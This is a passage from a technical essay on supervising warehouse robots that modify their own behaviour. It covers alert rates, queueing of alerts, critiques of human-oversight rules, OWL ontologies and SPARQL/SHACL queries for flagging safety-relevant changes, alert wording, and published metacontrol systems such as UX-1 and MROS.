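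ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response. Most of the warehouse's change records need none, so logging all 800 in a shift breaks no limit. Sending every record as an alert would give the supervisor 100 an hour, which is about 17 times the acceptable alarm rate. At nearly 17 every ten minutes, it would also count as an alarm flood for the whole shift. Keeping to the acceptable rate of six an hour, or 48 in a shift, means leaving at least 94% of the modifications out of the alerts.

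Even that figure may not apply to robots. A plant operator typically has minutes to respond to an alarm, and engineers have worked out the response in advance. Robot 7 could hit somebody within seconds, and there might be no written procedure for its next change. Robots that share a learned model can also become unsafe at the same time, so a supervisor might get no alerts for an hour and then 20 at once.

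The time each alert takes also matters as much as the number of alerts. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the supervisor handles them one at a time, taking s on average, then a standard queueing formula gives the average time W from an alert to its resolution:

W = s/(1 − λs)

The formula assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. It gives these results:

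| Average handling time | Six alerts an hour | Twelve alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.1 minutes | 1.25 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | The backlog keeps growing |

A supervisor can easily handle twelve alerts an hour if each takes one minute, but cannot keep up if each takes five. If each takes three minutes, the supervisor resolves an alert an average of 7.5 minutes after it arrives. If robot 7 uses the junction every five minutes, it will therefore usually cross again before the supervisor has resolved its alert. The warehouse should measure handling times before it adopts a limit from another industry.

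### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

Some critics think that better displays can't solve the underlying problem, because rules on human oversight assign people a task they can't do. Lisanne Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't pay attention for long to a system in which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

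Ben Green extended the criticism to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the organisations that chose the systems to the people who operate them. Responsibility could shift this way in the warehouse. If robot 7 had a collision at the junction after its new speed had been on the supervisor's screen for 20 minutes, the manufacturer could cite the log as proof that the information was available.

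Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which is part of the problem. But awareness is a weak remedy, because this bias appeared even in students who knew that the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable".

The experiments don't support the strongest form of the criticism, since Mercado's participants rejected 81% of the incorrect plans when they had the best display. But 37.5% of the plans were incorrect, and the program presented each plan for a decision. The criticism applies best to a supervisor who has to find four unsafe changes among 800 without help, so the useful replies to it are those that change this task.

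The most obvious response is to assign fewer robots to each supervisor. With five robots, a supervisor would face 200 modifications per shift, or 25 an hour, and could look at each robot four times as often. The warehouse would need four supervisors instead of one. Each supervisor's attention would be less divided, but staying vigilant might be harder with only one unsafe change to catch per shift.

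A better selection would show the supervisor only the few of the 800 modifications that fail a safety check. The supervisor would then decide what to do about those few instead of searching for problems, which is closer to what people did well in the experiments. This selection would still miss dangers that no check covers, such as a path too close to pickers on ladders.

Training can help if it includes the rare event. The students in the study by Tatasciore and colleagues had feedback throughout and 20 practice missions without the Recommender, but the fuller display didn't improve their rejection of bad advice. Because real weapons are rare, airports insert images of fictional ones into the X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners in practice and measures how many they miss. Eight simulated unsafe changes per shift would raise the number the warehouse supervisor encounters from 4 to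 12. A simulation must never hide a real alert, and the system should reveal each simulation as soon as the supervisor has responded.

Such tests would also meet Green's demand for evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before anyone relies on it. Collecting that evidence would take a while because, by the 3/n rule used earlier, a supervisor who caught all of 30 simulated changes could still be missing up to about 10% of such changes.

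The strongest reply is to restrict the robot without waiting for a person. When the stopping-distance check fails, robot 7 could return to 0.6 m/s, and the supervisor would decide only whether to lift the restriction. A 7.5-minute wait for that decision would slow some deliveries, but the safety of people at the junction would not depend on how quickly the supervisor responded. Using the earlier figure of 20 per restriction, restricting a robot for each of 48 alerts would mean a loss of 960 per shift. If those alerts included the four unsafe changes, the restrictions would avoid a loss of 8,000, using the earlier figure of 2,000 per unsafe change.

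The restricted state must itself be safe. For example, the robot mustn't halt in front of an emergency exit. The supervisor may also get used to lifting restrictions, especially after a run of false alarms, and the bias towards agreeing suggests that a confident message from the robot would encourage this. The interface should therefore block the release of robot 7 until its current settings have passed the stopping-distance check. Otherwise, a supervisor who clicks "release" out of habit could send it back through the junction at 1.1 m/s.

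## Describing changes in an ontology

To alert the supervisor to the few modifications that break a safety condition, a computer has to connect each modification to the behaviour it changes and to the harm that behaviour could do. One line of code could make these connections for robot 7 at one junction. But the warehouse has 20 robots, several learning components and perhaps more than one supplier, so it needs a way to represent the connections, such as an ontology, that also covers changes nobody has listed in advance.

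### Concepts, roles and individuals

In a description logic, an individual is a particular thing, such as robot 7, and a concept is a kind of thing, such as Modification. A role is a relation between two things, such as *alters*, which links a modification to the behaviour it changes.

An ontology's TBox contains its general axioms, such as "every speed change is a modification", which apply to every individual. The ABox contains recorded facts about particular individuals, such as robot 7's change at 10:42. In the warehouse, engineers would write the TBox in advance and rarely revise it, while the robots' software would add facts to the ABox all day.

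A reasoner can use the two together to check subsumption (whether everything that belongs to one concept must also belong to another) and consistency (whether all the statements can be true at once). It can also check whether a particular individual belongs to a concept, which is the check the warehouse most needs for robot 7's change.

Engineers usually write such ontologies in the Web Ontology Language OWL 2, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that calls concepts "classes" and roles "properties". Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues point out in *Towards an ontological core for cognitively justified robots* that OWL 2 corresponds essentially to the description logic SROIQ(D).

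*OCRA* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2022) explains why such a restricted language suits a running robot. First-order logic is more expressive and can state definitions more precisely, but a program using it may never find the answer to a query. A reasoner using OWL DL, the form of OWL based on description logic, always finishes in principle, though not always quickly.

### A small ontology for the warehouse

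The warehouse ontology needs the concepts Modification, Behaviour, SafetyFunction and StopMargin. The role *alters* links a modification to a behaviour, and *affects* links a modification to a safety function. The role *hasMargin* links a behaviour to its stopping margin, which is the visible distance minus the stopping distance. The property *metres* gives the margin's value.

In the axioms below, ⊑ means "is a kind of", ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", and ⊔ means "or". The expression ∃alters.UnsafeBehaviour covers anything that alters at least one unsafe behaviour.

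| Label | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | SpeedChange ⊑ Modification | Every speed change is a modification |
| T2 | PersonDetection ⊑ SafetyFunction | Detecting people is a safety function |
| T3 | NegativeMargin ≡ StopMargin ⊓ ∃metres.(< 0) | A negative margin is a stopping margin below zero |
| T4 | UnsafeBehaviour ≡ Behaviour ⊓ ∃hasMargin.NegativeMargin | An unsafe behaviour is one with a negative margin |
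| T5 | SafetyRelevantChange ≡ Modification ⊓ (∃alters.UnsafeBehaviour ⊔ ∃affects.SafetyFunction) | A safety-relevant change is a modification that alters an unsafe behaviour or affects a safety function |

T5 needs ≡ so that the reasoner can infer that a particular change is safety-relevant. With ⊑, the axiom would only state conditions that every safety-relevant change must meet.

The engineers also have to decide how broadly to use *affects*. Robot 7's change record lists stopping for people among the affected functions, and entering that as a fact would classify the change immediately. But using *affects* this broadly would classify every speed change in the warehouse the same way, including harmless ones in open aisles. In this ontology, *affects* therefore covers only changes to the components that carry out a safety function, such as the software that detects people.

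### Deriving that the junction change is safety-relevant

When robot 7 raises its speed, its software enters six facts. The number 212 is the new settings version.

| Label | Fact | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | SpeedChange(change212) | Change 212 is a speed change |
| F2 | alters(change212, crossing212) | It alters how robot 7 crosses the junction |
| F3 | Behaviour(crossing212) | The new crossing is a behaviour |
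| F4 | hasMargin(crossing212, margin212) | The new crossing has a margin |
| F5 | StopMargin(margin212) | This is a stopping margin |
| F6 | metres(margin212, −0.125) | Its value is −0.125 m |

The classification then follows in five steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | change212 is a Modification | F1 and T1 |
| 2 | margin212 is a NegativeMargin | F5, F6 and T3, because −0.125 is below zero |
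| 3 | crossing212 is an UnsafeBehaviour | F3, F4, step 2 and T4 |
| 4 | change212 alters an UnsafeBehaviour | F2 and step 3 |
| 5 | change212 is a SafetyRelevantChange | Steps 1 and 4 and T5 |

The same five axioms would also classify a change as safety-relevant if it gave a different robot a negative margin somewhere else. Many reasoners prove indirectly that change212 is a safety-relevant change, by adding the statement that it is *not* one and deriving a contradiction.

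An update to the software that detects people would need no margin. Once a fact links the update to that software, T2 makes the software's job a safety function, and T5 classifies the update.

### A battery update that stays unclassified

Later in the shift, robot 12 updates its battery model, which predicts how long its charge will last. Its software records a modification that changes the robot's charging behaviour. No fact gives that behaviour a negative margin or links the update to a safety function, so the reasoner doesn't classify the update as safety-relevant, and the supervisor gets no alert.

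The reasoner hasn't shown that the update is harmless, however. OWL 2 uses the open-world assumption, under which a statement may be true even if it doesn't follow from the recorded facts. The update may also have changed how robot 12 brakes on a low battery without anyone recording it. To prove that the update isn't safety-relevant, the engineers would need to add that it alters only the charging behaviour, that this behaviour has no negative margin, and that the update affects no safety function.

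A supervisor who takes the absence of an alert as a sign of safety is relying on the records being complete, which the reasoner can't guarantee.

### Finding changes that nobody has checked

The open-world assumption causes more trouble when the warehouse wants a list of unchecked changes. The engineers might define an unverified change as a modification without a passed stopping check:

UnverifiedChange ≡ Modification ⊓ ¬∃hasCheck.PassedStopCheck

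Here ¬ means "not". If robot 9 raises its speed and the records contain no check, the reasoner can't conclude that the change is unverified, because a passed check might exist without a record. Making the check compulsory with an axiom that every modification has a passed stopping check would be worse. The reasoner would then report no error and conclude that robot 9's change had passed a check that nobody recorded.

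A closed-world query instead treats anything missing from the records as false. The engineers could write one in SPARQL, the W3C's query language for this kind of data:

```
SELECT ?m WHERE {
  ?m a :Modification .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?m :hasCheck ?c . ?c a :PassedStopCheck }
}
```

This query returns every modification *m* with no passed stopping check *c* in the records. It should run after the reasoner has added its conclusions, because robot 7's software recorded change212 only as a speed change. It also has to specify the stopping check, because change212 passed the check against the general speed cap and a search for changes without any passed check would miss it.

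The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), another W3C standard, can test whole records in this way. Engineers describe what a complete record must contain, and a SHACL program lists the records that don't match the description. For the warehouse, they could require all nine fields of the change record and a passed stopping check.

Both methods give wrong answers when data is missing, but the engineers can choose which kind of error they get. If a network fault deletes an hour of check results, a search for missing passes returns too many changes, while a search for recorded failures returns too few. Extra alerts would annoy the supervisor, but a missed alert could leave robot 7 crossing the junction at 1.1 m/s.

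### Arithmetic from another program

The reasoner can compare a margin of −0.125 with zero, but it can't calculate that margin. OWL 2 can't compute the braking distance v²/(2a) or even subtract the stopping distance from the visible distance, so another program has to supply the margin. The reasoner can't check whether that program used the right figures. If a misplaced pallet has made the recorded sight distance outdated, the conclusion can be false even though every logical step is valid.

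Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues divided the work similarly in a laboratory task where a person and a robot filled a tray together. A program used positions and speeds, measured 100 times a second, to calculate how soon the robot and the person's hand would collide if both kept moving as they were. It converted the result into a low, medium or high risk, and only this level went into the ontology. The robot stopped when the risk was high.

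### Time, uncertainty and exceptions

Description logic has no built-in way to represent time, so the warehouse ontology gives each version its own individuals. When the engineer restores the old speed, the software creates crossing213 with a margin of +0.40 m, and crossing212 remains in the records as unsafe. If both versions shared one individual, the old negative margin would still make the crossing count as unsafe after the repair.

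Reusing the same margin could do even more damage. If an axiom allowed each margin only one value, entering both −0.125 and 0.40 would make the ontology inconsistent. Any statement follows logically from a contradiction, so the reasoner could no longer distinguish robot 7's change from the battery update. Sensor data can also cause contradictions, as when an object has enough features to fit two concepts that an axiom declares mutually exclusive. Borgo and colleagues describe such cases and suggest resolving them with information about how reliable each sensor is in that setting.

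The OCRA project developed an ontology for collaboration and changes of plan. Its version in first-order logic can relate an agent, a goal, and the period during which the agent has that goal. OWL roles link only two things, so the OWL version omits the period and is less precise. It therefore accepts as a collaboration a case in which the robot abandons the shared goal partway through. The researchers suggest adding a separate relation for each instant, but their example of a one-hour task needs 3,600 of them.

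OWL 2 doesn't handle probabilities either. If robot 7's stopping distance were somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75 m, its margin would be between +0.05 and −0.05 m. The simplest solution is to record the lowest margin, −0.05 m, so that the reasoner classifies the change unless the whole range is safe.

For vaguer judgements, Borgo and colleagues propose concepts based on weighted features. In their example, an object counts as a mug if it has any two of four features, such as a handle and a circular base. The warehouse could define a suspicious change the same way, using features such as raising the speed, altering the braking, taking effect near pickers, and coming from a component that has made an unsafe change before. A program could learn the weights from past cases, and engineers could still read the resulting definition. But a negative stopping margin should trigger an alert regardless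 of the total weight, because a change with no other suspicious features can still injure somebody.

Exceptions are also awkward, because adding a fact in description logic never removes a conclusion. If the warehouse closes the crossing aisle to people during stocktaking, recording the closure won't stop the reasoner from classifying change212 as safety-relevant.

It is safer to leave T4's definition alone and have the alerting software hold back the message only while it has a current record that the aisle is closed to people. If the engineers instead rewrote T4 to cover only places that are *not* closed to people, the reasoner would have to prove that the aisle wasn't closed, and it would fail to classify a dangerous change if nobody had recorded the aisle's status.

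### What existing robot ontologies can describe

The warehouse could take some of its vocabulary from the several robot ontologies that already exist. Researchers often evaluate these ontologies with competency questions, which the designers choose in advance and the ontology must be able to answer.

| Ontology | What it offers for describing change | How its developers evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
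| IEEE 1872 and extensions | General terms for robots, their parts and their surroundings | Expert agreement through the IEEE's standards process |
| OASys | The structure and functions of autonomous systems | Engineering case studies on test systems |
| SOMA with MOI | Events, causes, changes of state and running software | Nine competency questions and queries on example data |
| OCRA | The old plan, the new plan, the goal and the reason for switching | Twelve competency questions and six borderline cases |

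IEEE 1872, published in 2015, is a core vocabulary for robotics, and extensions such as IEEE 1872.2, for autonomous robots, cover specialised areas. The core vocabulary would help suppliers use the same words for a robot and its parts, but the warehouse would probably have to add its own concept of a modification.

OASys, the Ontology for Autonomous Systems from the Technical University of Madrid, is mainly for engineers who design such systems. Its developers wrote it largely in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams. According to Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, parts of UML lack the formal semantics needed for automatic reasoning. An engineer could use OASys to document which component serves which function, but would have to translate it before a reasoner could classify robot 7's change.

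SOMA was designed to describe a robot's physical activities and to interpret logs of its experience. *Towards an Ontology for Robot Introspection and Metacognition*, by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, extends it with the Meta-Ontology for Introspection (MOI), which covers what happens inside the robot's software. In MOI, one event directly causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. One event affects another if the second would have turned out differently had the first taken a different course or had a different outcome. For example, the training run that raised robot 7's speed affected every later crossing of the junction.

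MOI can also represent how the software derived one piece of information from another. If an engineer found that the recorded delivery times were wrong, a query could return everything derived from them, provided the software had logged each step. This would be more useful to the developer or the accident investigator than to the supervisor.

Nolte and colleagues drew up their nine questions with developers of the robot software that was meant to use MOI, then ran test queries on example data. One query searches for actions with causally independent parts. It treats parts as independent if no causal link between them is recorded, so it relies on complete records, as does the warehouse's search for unchecked changes. The researchers acknowledge that MOI still needs evaluation in real applications.

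OCRA comes closest to a record of what changed and why. It defines a plan adaptation as an event in which an agent carrying out a plan switches to another plan for the same goal because of its present or expected situation. In the tray experiment, the person filled compartment 19 before the robot got there. Queries then returned the old plan (fill compartment 19), the new plan (fill compartment 4), the reason (compartment 19 was full) and the unchanged goal (fill the tray).

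Robot 7's new speed doesn't fit this definition well. The robot still crosses the same junction to make the same delivery, and it changed the setting because of many past trips rather than the situation it was in. A robot that takes another aisle because a pallet blocks its route would fit much better, even though its software might not have changed. A warehouse that used OCRA to detect modifications would therefore miss robot 7's change and record many detours as modifications.

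The OCRA team argues that answering the competency questions proves that the ontology meets its requirements. The team set those requirements itself, and the experiment didn't test whether the answers help anybody supervise a robot. The six borderline cases are more informative because they show where the definitions fail. The first-order version correctly excluded all six, while the OWL version excluded five and wrongly accepted the robot that abandoned the shared goal.

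### Robots that add their own concepts

A robot may encounter things that its designers gave it no concept for. *Maintaining Structured Experiences for Robots via Human Demonstrations* (Buoncompagni, 2018) describes a system that learns a new concept from a single demonstration. A user arranges objects on a table, and the robot records relations between them, such as which object is to the right of which. It then counts each kind of relation and uses the counts as minimum requirements for the new concept.

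For example, a keyboard connected to a mouse and a monitor would produce the concept of a scene with at least one keyboard connected to a mouse and at least one connected to a monitor. An OWL reasoner then infers how the new concept relates to those learned earlier. The whole process took 3.3 seconds on average.

Because the requirements are only minimums, a crowded scene can also satisfy concepts learned from simpler scenes. The system therefore calculates what share of the scene's relations each concept covers. In one test, two earlier concepts matched a scene but covered only 21% and 8% of its relations. Both were below the 40% threshold, so the robot learned a new concept.

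The robot saw five different arrangements of objects but learned only four concepts, because it mistook the last arrangement for one it had already seen. The objects were at different distances, but its vocabulary described only their relative directions. A warehouse robot with this vocabulary couldn't distinguish a person 0.3 m to its right from one 3 m to its right.

Buoncompagni also found the system fragile. If it mistook a cone for a cylinder, it would learn a concept unrelated to the others, so the user had to filter out such errors. To cope with uncertain observations, a later version used fuzzy logic, in which a relation can hold to a degree.

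Seidita, Mosca and Chella (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Runtime Ontology Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, use a large language model to interpret observations. The model receives a structured description of an object and proposes subject-predicate-object statements. A separate program checks that these statements are well formed and compatible with the existing ontology before adding them. In the paper's example, a robot in a music classroom sees a piano. The ontology has no concept of a musical instrument, so the program adds that concept and records the piano as an instance of it. When the robot later sees a violin, the program adds only the violin, as another instance.

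The researchers tested whether the system could retrieve what it had stored, using 100 queries about what one could do with an object. The records contained answers to half of them. The system answered 96 queries correctly. It failed to find four of the 50 stored facts (8%) and never claimed to have a fact that was absent. By the 3/n rule used earlier, zero false claims in the other 50 queries still allows a true rate of up to about 6%.

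This test did not measure whether the new concepts were correct, and the researchers left processing time and the effect on the robot's reasoning for later work. A false statement can still be well formed, so if the camera mistook a person for a shelf, the program's formal checks might not detect the error.

A warehouse robot with this system could add the concept of a ladder after seeing one for the first time. The new concept alone wouldn't protect a picker standing on the ladder, because no axiom would connect ladders with people. Somebody would have to add that axiom and a safety condition for robots that pass nearby.

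Extensions to the ontology can change which alerts the supervisor receives, so they need change records too. If the robot could add statements but not edit or delete them, it couldn't undo the classification of change212, though it could still make the ontology inconsistent. This restriction wouldn't protect the search for unchecked changes, because adding one false record of a passed stopping check would remove a change from the list. The learning component must therefore not have permission to write check results.

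In *Ontological challenges to Cohabitation with Self-taught Robots*, Borgo doubts that people's concepts will fit robots that learn without human guidance. He imagines a robot that divides the world into goals, things to build and things to dismantle, and reclassifies everything as its situation changes. His argument is speculative, as he acknowledges, but it also applies to today's neural networks. Robot 7's learned model might group places by how much they delay a delivery and have no category equivalent to a blind junction. The robot's reasons would then be hard to express in the warehouse's vocabulary, but engineers could still measure its stopping margin, which depends only on how the robot behaves.

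### Whether an ontology is worth the cost

An ontology would be excessive for robot 7 alone. A simple rule that raises an alert when the margin falls below zero gives the same result as the five axioms, and an ordinary database can list the changes that have no passed check.

The advantage grows with the number of different robots and components. If the warehouse bought a forklift with a bumper that stops it on contact, the engineers could declare the bumper a safety function in one axiom. T5 would then cover any recorded modification that affected the bumper. With separate rules for each supplier's robots, someone would have to find and update every rule that listed the safety functions.

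A careful programmer could get much of this from a database with a table of categories. An ontology also lets a reasoner check whether the definitions contradict each other. For example, one supplier might classify emergency braking as a behaviour and another as a safety function, even though an axiom rules out anything being both. The reasoner would report that nothing could count as emergency braking, and the engineers could fix the definitions before connecting any robots.

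Shared definitions also matter to people. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared 11 published definitions of collaboration, only two of them formal, and warned that using such terms loosely can confuse risk assessments. The warehouse could benefit from agreeing on what counts as a safety function even if it never ran a reasoner.

Building the ontology takes people who understand both the logic and the warehouse. They must write programs that translate each robot's logs into facts, and revise them when a supplier changes the log format. A shift with 800 modifications, at six facts each, would produce 4,800 facts, too many to enter by hand. A translation error could affect hundreds of records before anyone noticed. The ontology also needs maintenance because, as Seidita and colleagues point out, a fixed ontology gradually stops matching its surroundings as they change.

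The stopping check that restricts robot 7 should remain a plain rule in the runtime monitor, where it would keep working even if the ontology became inconsistent. The ontology can link a failed check to the component that caused it and to other robots that use the same component, so the supervisor also learns about robots that may soon make the same change.

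## Producing alerts in real time

When robot 7's new speed takes effect at 10:42, the robot may be only minutes from its next trip through the blind junction. Before that trip, a program has to slow the robot down and the supervisor has to learn what happened. Slowing the robot requires one comparison, which a runtime monitor can make in milliseconds. Working out what the change affects requires the ontology, and ontology-based systems have usually taken a second or two to respond.

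### From the monitor to the screen

The information passes through five programs:

| Step | Program | What it does for robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runtime monitor | Subtracts the stopping distance of 0.825 m from the visible 0.70 m, gets −0.125 m and limits the robot to 0.6 m/s at the junction |
| 2 | Translator | Adds the six facts about change 212 to the ontology |
| 3 | Reasoner | Classifies the change as safety-relevant |
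| 4 | Priority rule | Ranks the alert against any others that are waiting |
| 5 | HMI | Shows the alert and the available commands |

The monitor applies the speed limit without waiting for the other four. If the reasoner crashes or returns no result within about ten seconds, the HMI should show a plain alert based only on the failed check. The supervisor would then not see which other robots use the same component, but would still learn that robot 7's new speed is unsafe.

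The reasoner doesn't rank changes, so ranking them requires a separate rule. A simple rule puts alerts about robots without a working restriction first, then sorts by how badly and how soon each robot could hurt somebody. An alert about a robot that had ignored its speed limit would therefore come before the one about robot 7.

The speed at impact is a better guide to the severity of an injury than the margin is. With a margin of −0.125 m, robot 7 would hit a standing person at 0.5 m/s. A robot with the same margin and brakes four times as strong would hit the person at 1 m/s, because it must have been moving faster to need the same distance to stop.

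### What the alert says

The alert for robot 7 could read:

> **Robot 7 is limited to 0.6 m/s because its new speed is unsafe at the blind junction.** At 10:42 it raised its crossing speed from 0.6 to 1.1 m/s. At that speed it needs 0.83 m to stop but can see only 0.70 m. With the limit on, it can stop for someone standing still but could still hit someone walking towards it. You can hold the robot in a safe place or let it continue at 0.6 m/s. Either way, you'll need to call the engineer, who can restore the old setting. If you don't respond, the limit will stay on and the robot will park in bay 3 after five minutes.

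The full text takes about half a minute to read, so the headline has to be enough for a supervisor who reads nothing else. The only direct command is to hold the robot, because the Machinery Regulation's supervisory function doesn't let the supervisor change a speed setting. Without the warning about people walking, the supervisor could mistake the limit for a complete solution. That warning is easy to leave out because the old speed had the same weakness.

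If the supervisor doesn't respond, the robot must end up in a safer state. For example, the HMI could add a sound after one minute and alert a second person, such as the shift manager, after three. After five minutes, robot 7 would park in a bay away from emergency exits. Pressing "seen" should turn off the sound, but the alert should stay on the screen until robot 7's settings pass the stopping check. A warehouse with many false alerts might choose a longer wait, because every unanswered alert takes a robot out of service.

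### How long reasoning can take in theory

The main reasoning tasks for full OWL 2 are N2EXPTIME-complete, so even an idealised computer that always guessed correctly could need a number of steps that grows roughly like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the ontology. For n = 10, this number has 309 digits.

Real ontologies rarely come near this worst case, and the warehouse's five axioms certainly don't. But a supplier could add axioms that make reasoning much slower, and nobody could promise in advance how long an answer would take. The W3C therefore defined three restricted profiles of OWL 2 with better guarantees:

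| Profile | Worst case | What it gives up | Can it express T4 and T5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL | Polynomial time | "Not", "or", "only", inverse roles and counting | Yes, as one-way axioms, with the "or" in T5 split in two |
| RL | Polynomial time | Inferring that unrecorded things exist, and "or" in conclusions | Yes, as one-way axioms from the conditions to the class |
| QL | About as cheap as a database query as the data grows | Most conditions about the thing at the other end of a role | No, because it can't require the altered behaviour to be an unsafe one |

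In EL, the engineers would write one axiom for modifications that alter an unsafe behaviour and another for modifications that affect a safety function. They could no longer infer that every safety-relevant change does one or the other, but the alerts don't depend on that inference.

None of the three profiles allows a numeric threshold such as "below zero" in T3. RL has a built-in type for negative whole numbers, so engineers could record the margin as −125 mm and use that type in the axiom, but the type can't express a warning level of 200 mm. It is simpler to have the monitor make the comparison and record margin212 as a negative margin.

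Many robot systems instead combine OWL with the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), whose if-then rules can compare numbers and do arithmetic. A SWRL rule could therefore calculate the whole stopping margin. Reasoning with unrestricted SWRL is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every question in finite time, so reasoners usually apply the rules only to named individuals. In the warehouse, the monitor should still do the calculation.

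### Keeping up with new facts

By the end of a shift, the ontology holds 4,800 facts about modifications. A reasoner that started over after every change would reconsider all of them to classify one new speed setting. An incremental reasoner keeps its earlier conclusions and applies only the axioms that match something new. For change212, it processes only the six new facts and the five steps that follow from them.

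Removing a fact is harder. Suppose the engineer measures the junction again and finds that robot 7 can see 0.90 m, which makes the margin +0.075 m. One common method first deletes every conclusion that depended on the old margin, including the conclusion that change212 is safety-relevant. It then restores any conclusion that still follows from other facts. For instance, if change212 had also affected the detection of people, it would still be safety-relevant.

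Stream reasoning limits the work further by considering only a recent window of data, such as the last ten minutes. This suits passing events such as repeated sensor faults, but it is dangerous for settings. Robot 7's speed change would drop out of the window at 10:52, while the robot could still be using the new speed. The warehouse should keep each setting in the ontology until another replaces it, then move the old one to the log.

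### The UX-1 mine explorer

The best-developed systems similar to this pipeline come from metacontrol, in which a second controller monitors a robot's hardware and software and reconfigures them when something fails. An early test case was UX-1, an underwater robot for surveying flooded mines. Hernandez Corbato, Milosevic and colleagues wrote its fault-diagnosis rules in OWL and SWRL and tried them on hypothetical failures (*Meta-control and self awareness for the UX-1 autonomous underwater robot*). Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues then ran a version on a simulated UX-1 (*Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy*, 2021).

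Its ontology, TOMASys, links each function, such as moving forward, to alternative designs and to the components that each design needs. When a thruster fails, the system works as follows:

1. The monitor reports the fault, and the software records the thruster as failed.
2. One rule marks the current configuration as faulty because it needs that thruster.
3. A second rule marks the robot's current objective, such as moving forward, as failing.
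4. A third rule excludes every design that needs the failed thruster.
5. The metacontroller selects the best of the remaining designs.

In one test, the new design kept the other thruster on the damaged side at normal power and halved the power of the two on the opposite side, so the robot stayed balanced.

Aguado and colleagues compared this with a simpler program that switched off the matching thruster on the opposite side. They ran both on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-6700 processor and 16 GB of memory.

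| Failed thruster | Response with the reasoner | Response without it | Course time with the reasoner | Course time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for moving forward | 1.81 s | 0.91 s | 168.7 s | 203.2 s |
| One for moving up and down | 1.09 s | 0.72 s | 88.3 s | 113.1 s |

The reasoner took up to 0.9 seconds longer to respond but saved 25 to 35 seconds on the course, because it kept a working thruster in use. Aguado and colleagues give only one figure for each test, so the exact differences may not be reliable. They identify reasoning as the bottleneck, even though this ontology had only 13 general rules and the robot only eight thrusters.

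The system also didn't cancel its conclusion that an objective was failing when a repair was recorded, so the metacontroller's own code had to clear the old status. The warehouse avoids this problem by giving each version its own individuals.

### Later systems for ROS

*MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2020) packages metacontrol for ROS and tests it on a simulated mobile robot crossing a factory floor. Its safety monitor resembles the check for robot 7. It compares the robot's braking distance d with the distance P to the closest obstacle ahead. Safety is 1 if P is at least d, and P/d otherwise. When safety falls below the required 0.6, the reasoner looks for another configuration, such as one with a lower maximum speed.

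The researchers collected 6,727 runs with and without metacontrol. With metacontrol, the robot broke its safety limit 0.96% of the time, down from 2.5%, and succeeded in 78.5% of its missions, up from 65.2%. When the researchers disabled the laser scanner, the robot always failed without metacontrol but completed 73% of its missions with it.

Their safety formula would still miss the danger at the junction. With a person standing 0.70 m ahead, robot 7 would score 0.70/0.825, or about 0.85, well above the 0.6 threshold, even though it would hit the person. With nobody in view, it could score a perfect 1, because the formula counts only obstacles the robot detects, not what the shelving might hide. The researchers chose the threshold for their own experiment, and a good average result doesn't make a safety measure suitable for a blind corner.

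*MROS* (Rezende Silva, Bozhinoski et al., 2023) describes how a developer sets up the same framework. The developer writes a small monitoring program for each quality of interest, such as safety or energy. Each monitor publishes its readings as standard ROS diagnostic messages, which the reasoner uses to choose among the robot's configurations. The factory robot had 27. Other programs can read these messages too, so a warehouse could connect a human-machine interface to them without rebuilding the robot's software.

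*SUAVE* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2023) presents a shared test for ROS 2 in which a simulated underwater robot has to find and follow a pipeline. OWL-based metacontrol reduced the average search time from about 188 to 107 seconds, with 20 runs for each setup. One of the metacontrol rules marks a configuration as faulty when the measured visibility is lower than that configuration needs, a kind of numeric comparison that the OWL 2 profiles exclude.

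*ROSA* replaced OWL with TypeDB, a database with its own rule-based reasoner, and compared several systems on the same pipeline task, with 100 runs each. One was a behaviour tree, a hand-written decision structure with no ontology. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and adds how far robot 7 would travel in the same time at 1.1 m/s. In rows with two figures, the first is for a thruster failure while moving forward and the second for the event named in brackets.

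| System | Reaction time | Distance at 1.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree (change in visibility) | 0.08 s and 0.10 s | 0.09 m and 0.11 m |
| OWL-based metacontrol for ROS 2 (change in visibility) | 1.55 s and 0.82 s | 1.71 m and 0.90 m |
| *ROSA* (change in visibility) | 1.24 s and 1.57 s | 1.36 m and 1.73 m |
| UX-1 metacontrol (failure while moving vertically) | 1.81 s and 1.09 s | 1.99 m and 1.20 m |
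| MROS on the factory robot, including restarting programs | About 4.3 s | 4.73 m |

Switching away from OWL made the system faster in one test and slower in the other. The behaviour tree reacted at least eight times as fast as either ontology-based system. All three still found the pipeline in 84 to 89 seconds on average, because an extra second hardly mattered for that task.

### What these systems have not tested

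All the reaction times in the table come from simulations, and there is less evidence from physical robots. Bozhinoski and colleagues also demonstrated their framework on a two-armed robot that builds a pyramid of wooden blocks. When they blocked one arm, the framework switched to a program that used the other arm and moved the base to reach the blocks. This shows that the framework can recover from a fault, but they didn't measure how often or how quickly it does so.

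Sijs and colleagues put a different knowledge base on a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, though the results section of their preprint is still in note form. They criticise TOMASys for using numbers only to decide whether a component is available. If numbers were used only that way, an alert about robot 7 would leave out the size of the margin, which the supervisor needs to see.

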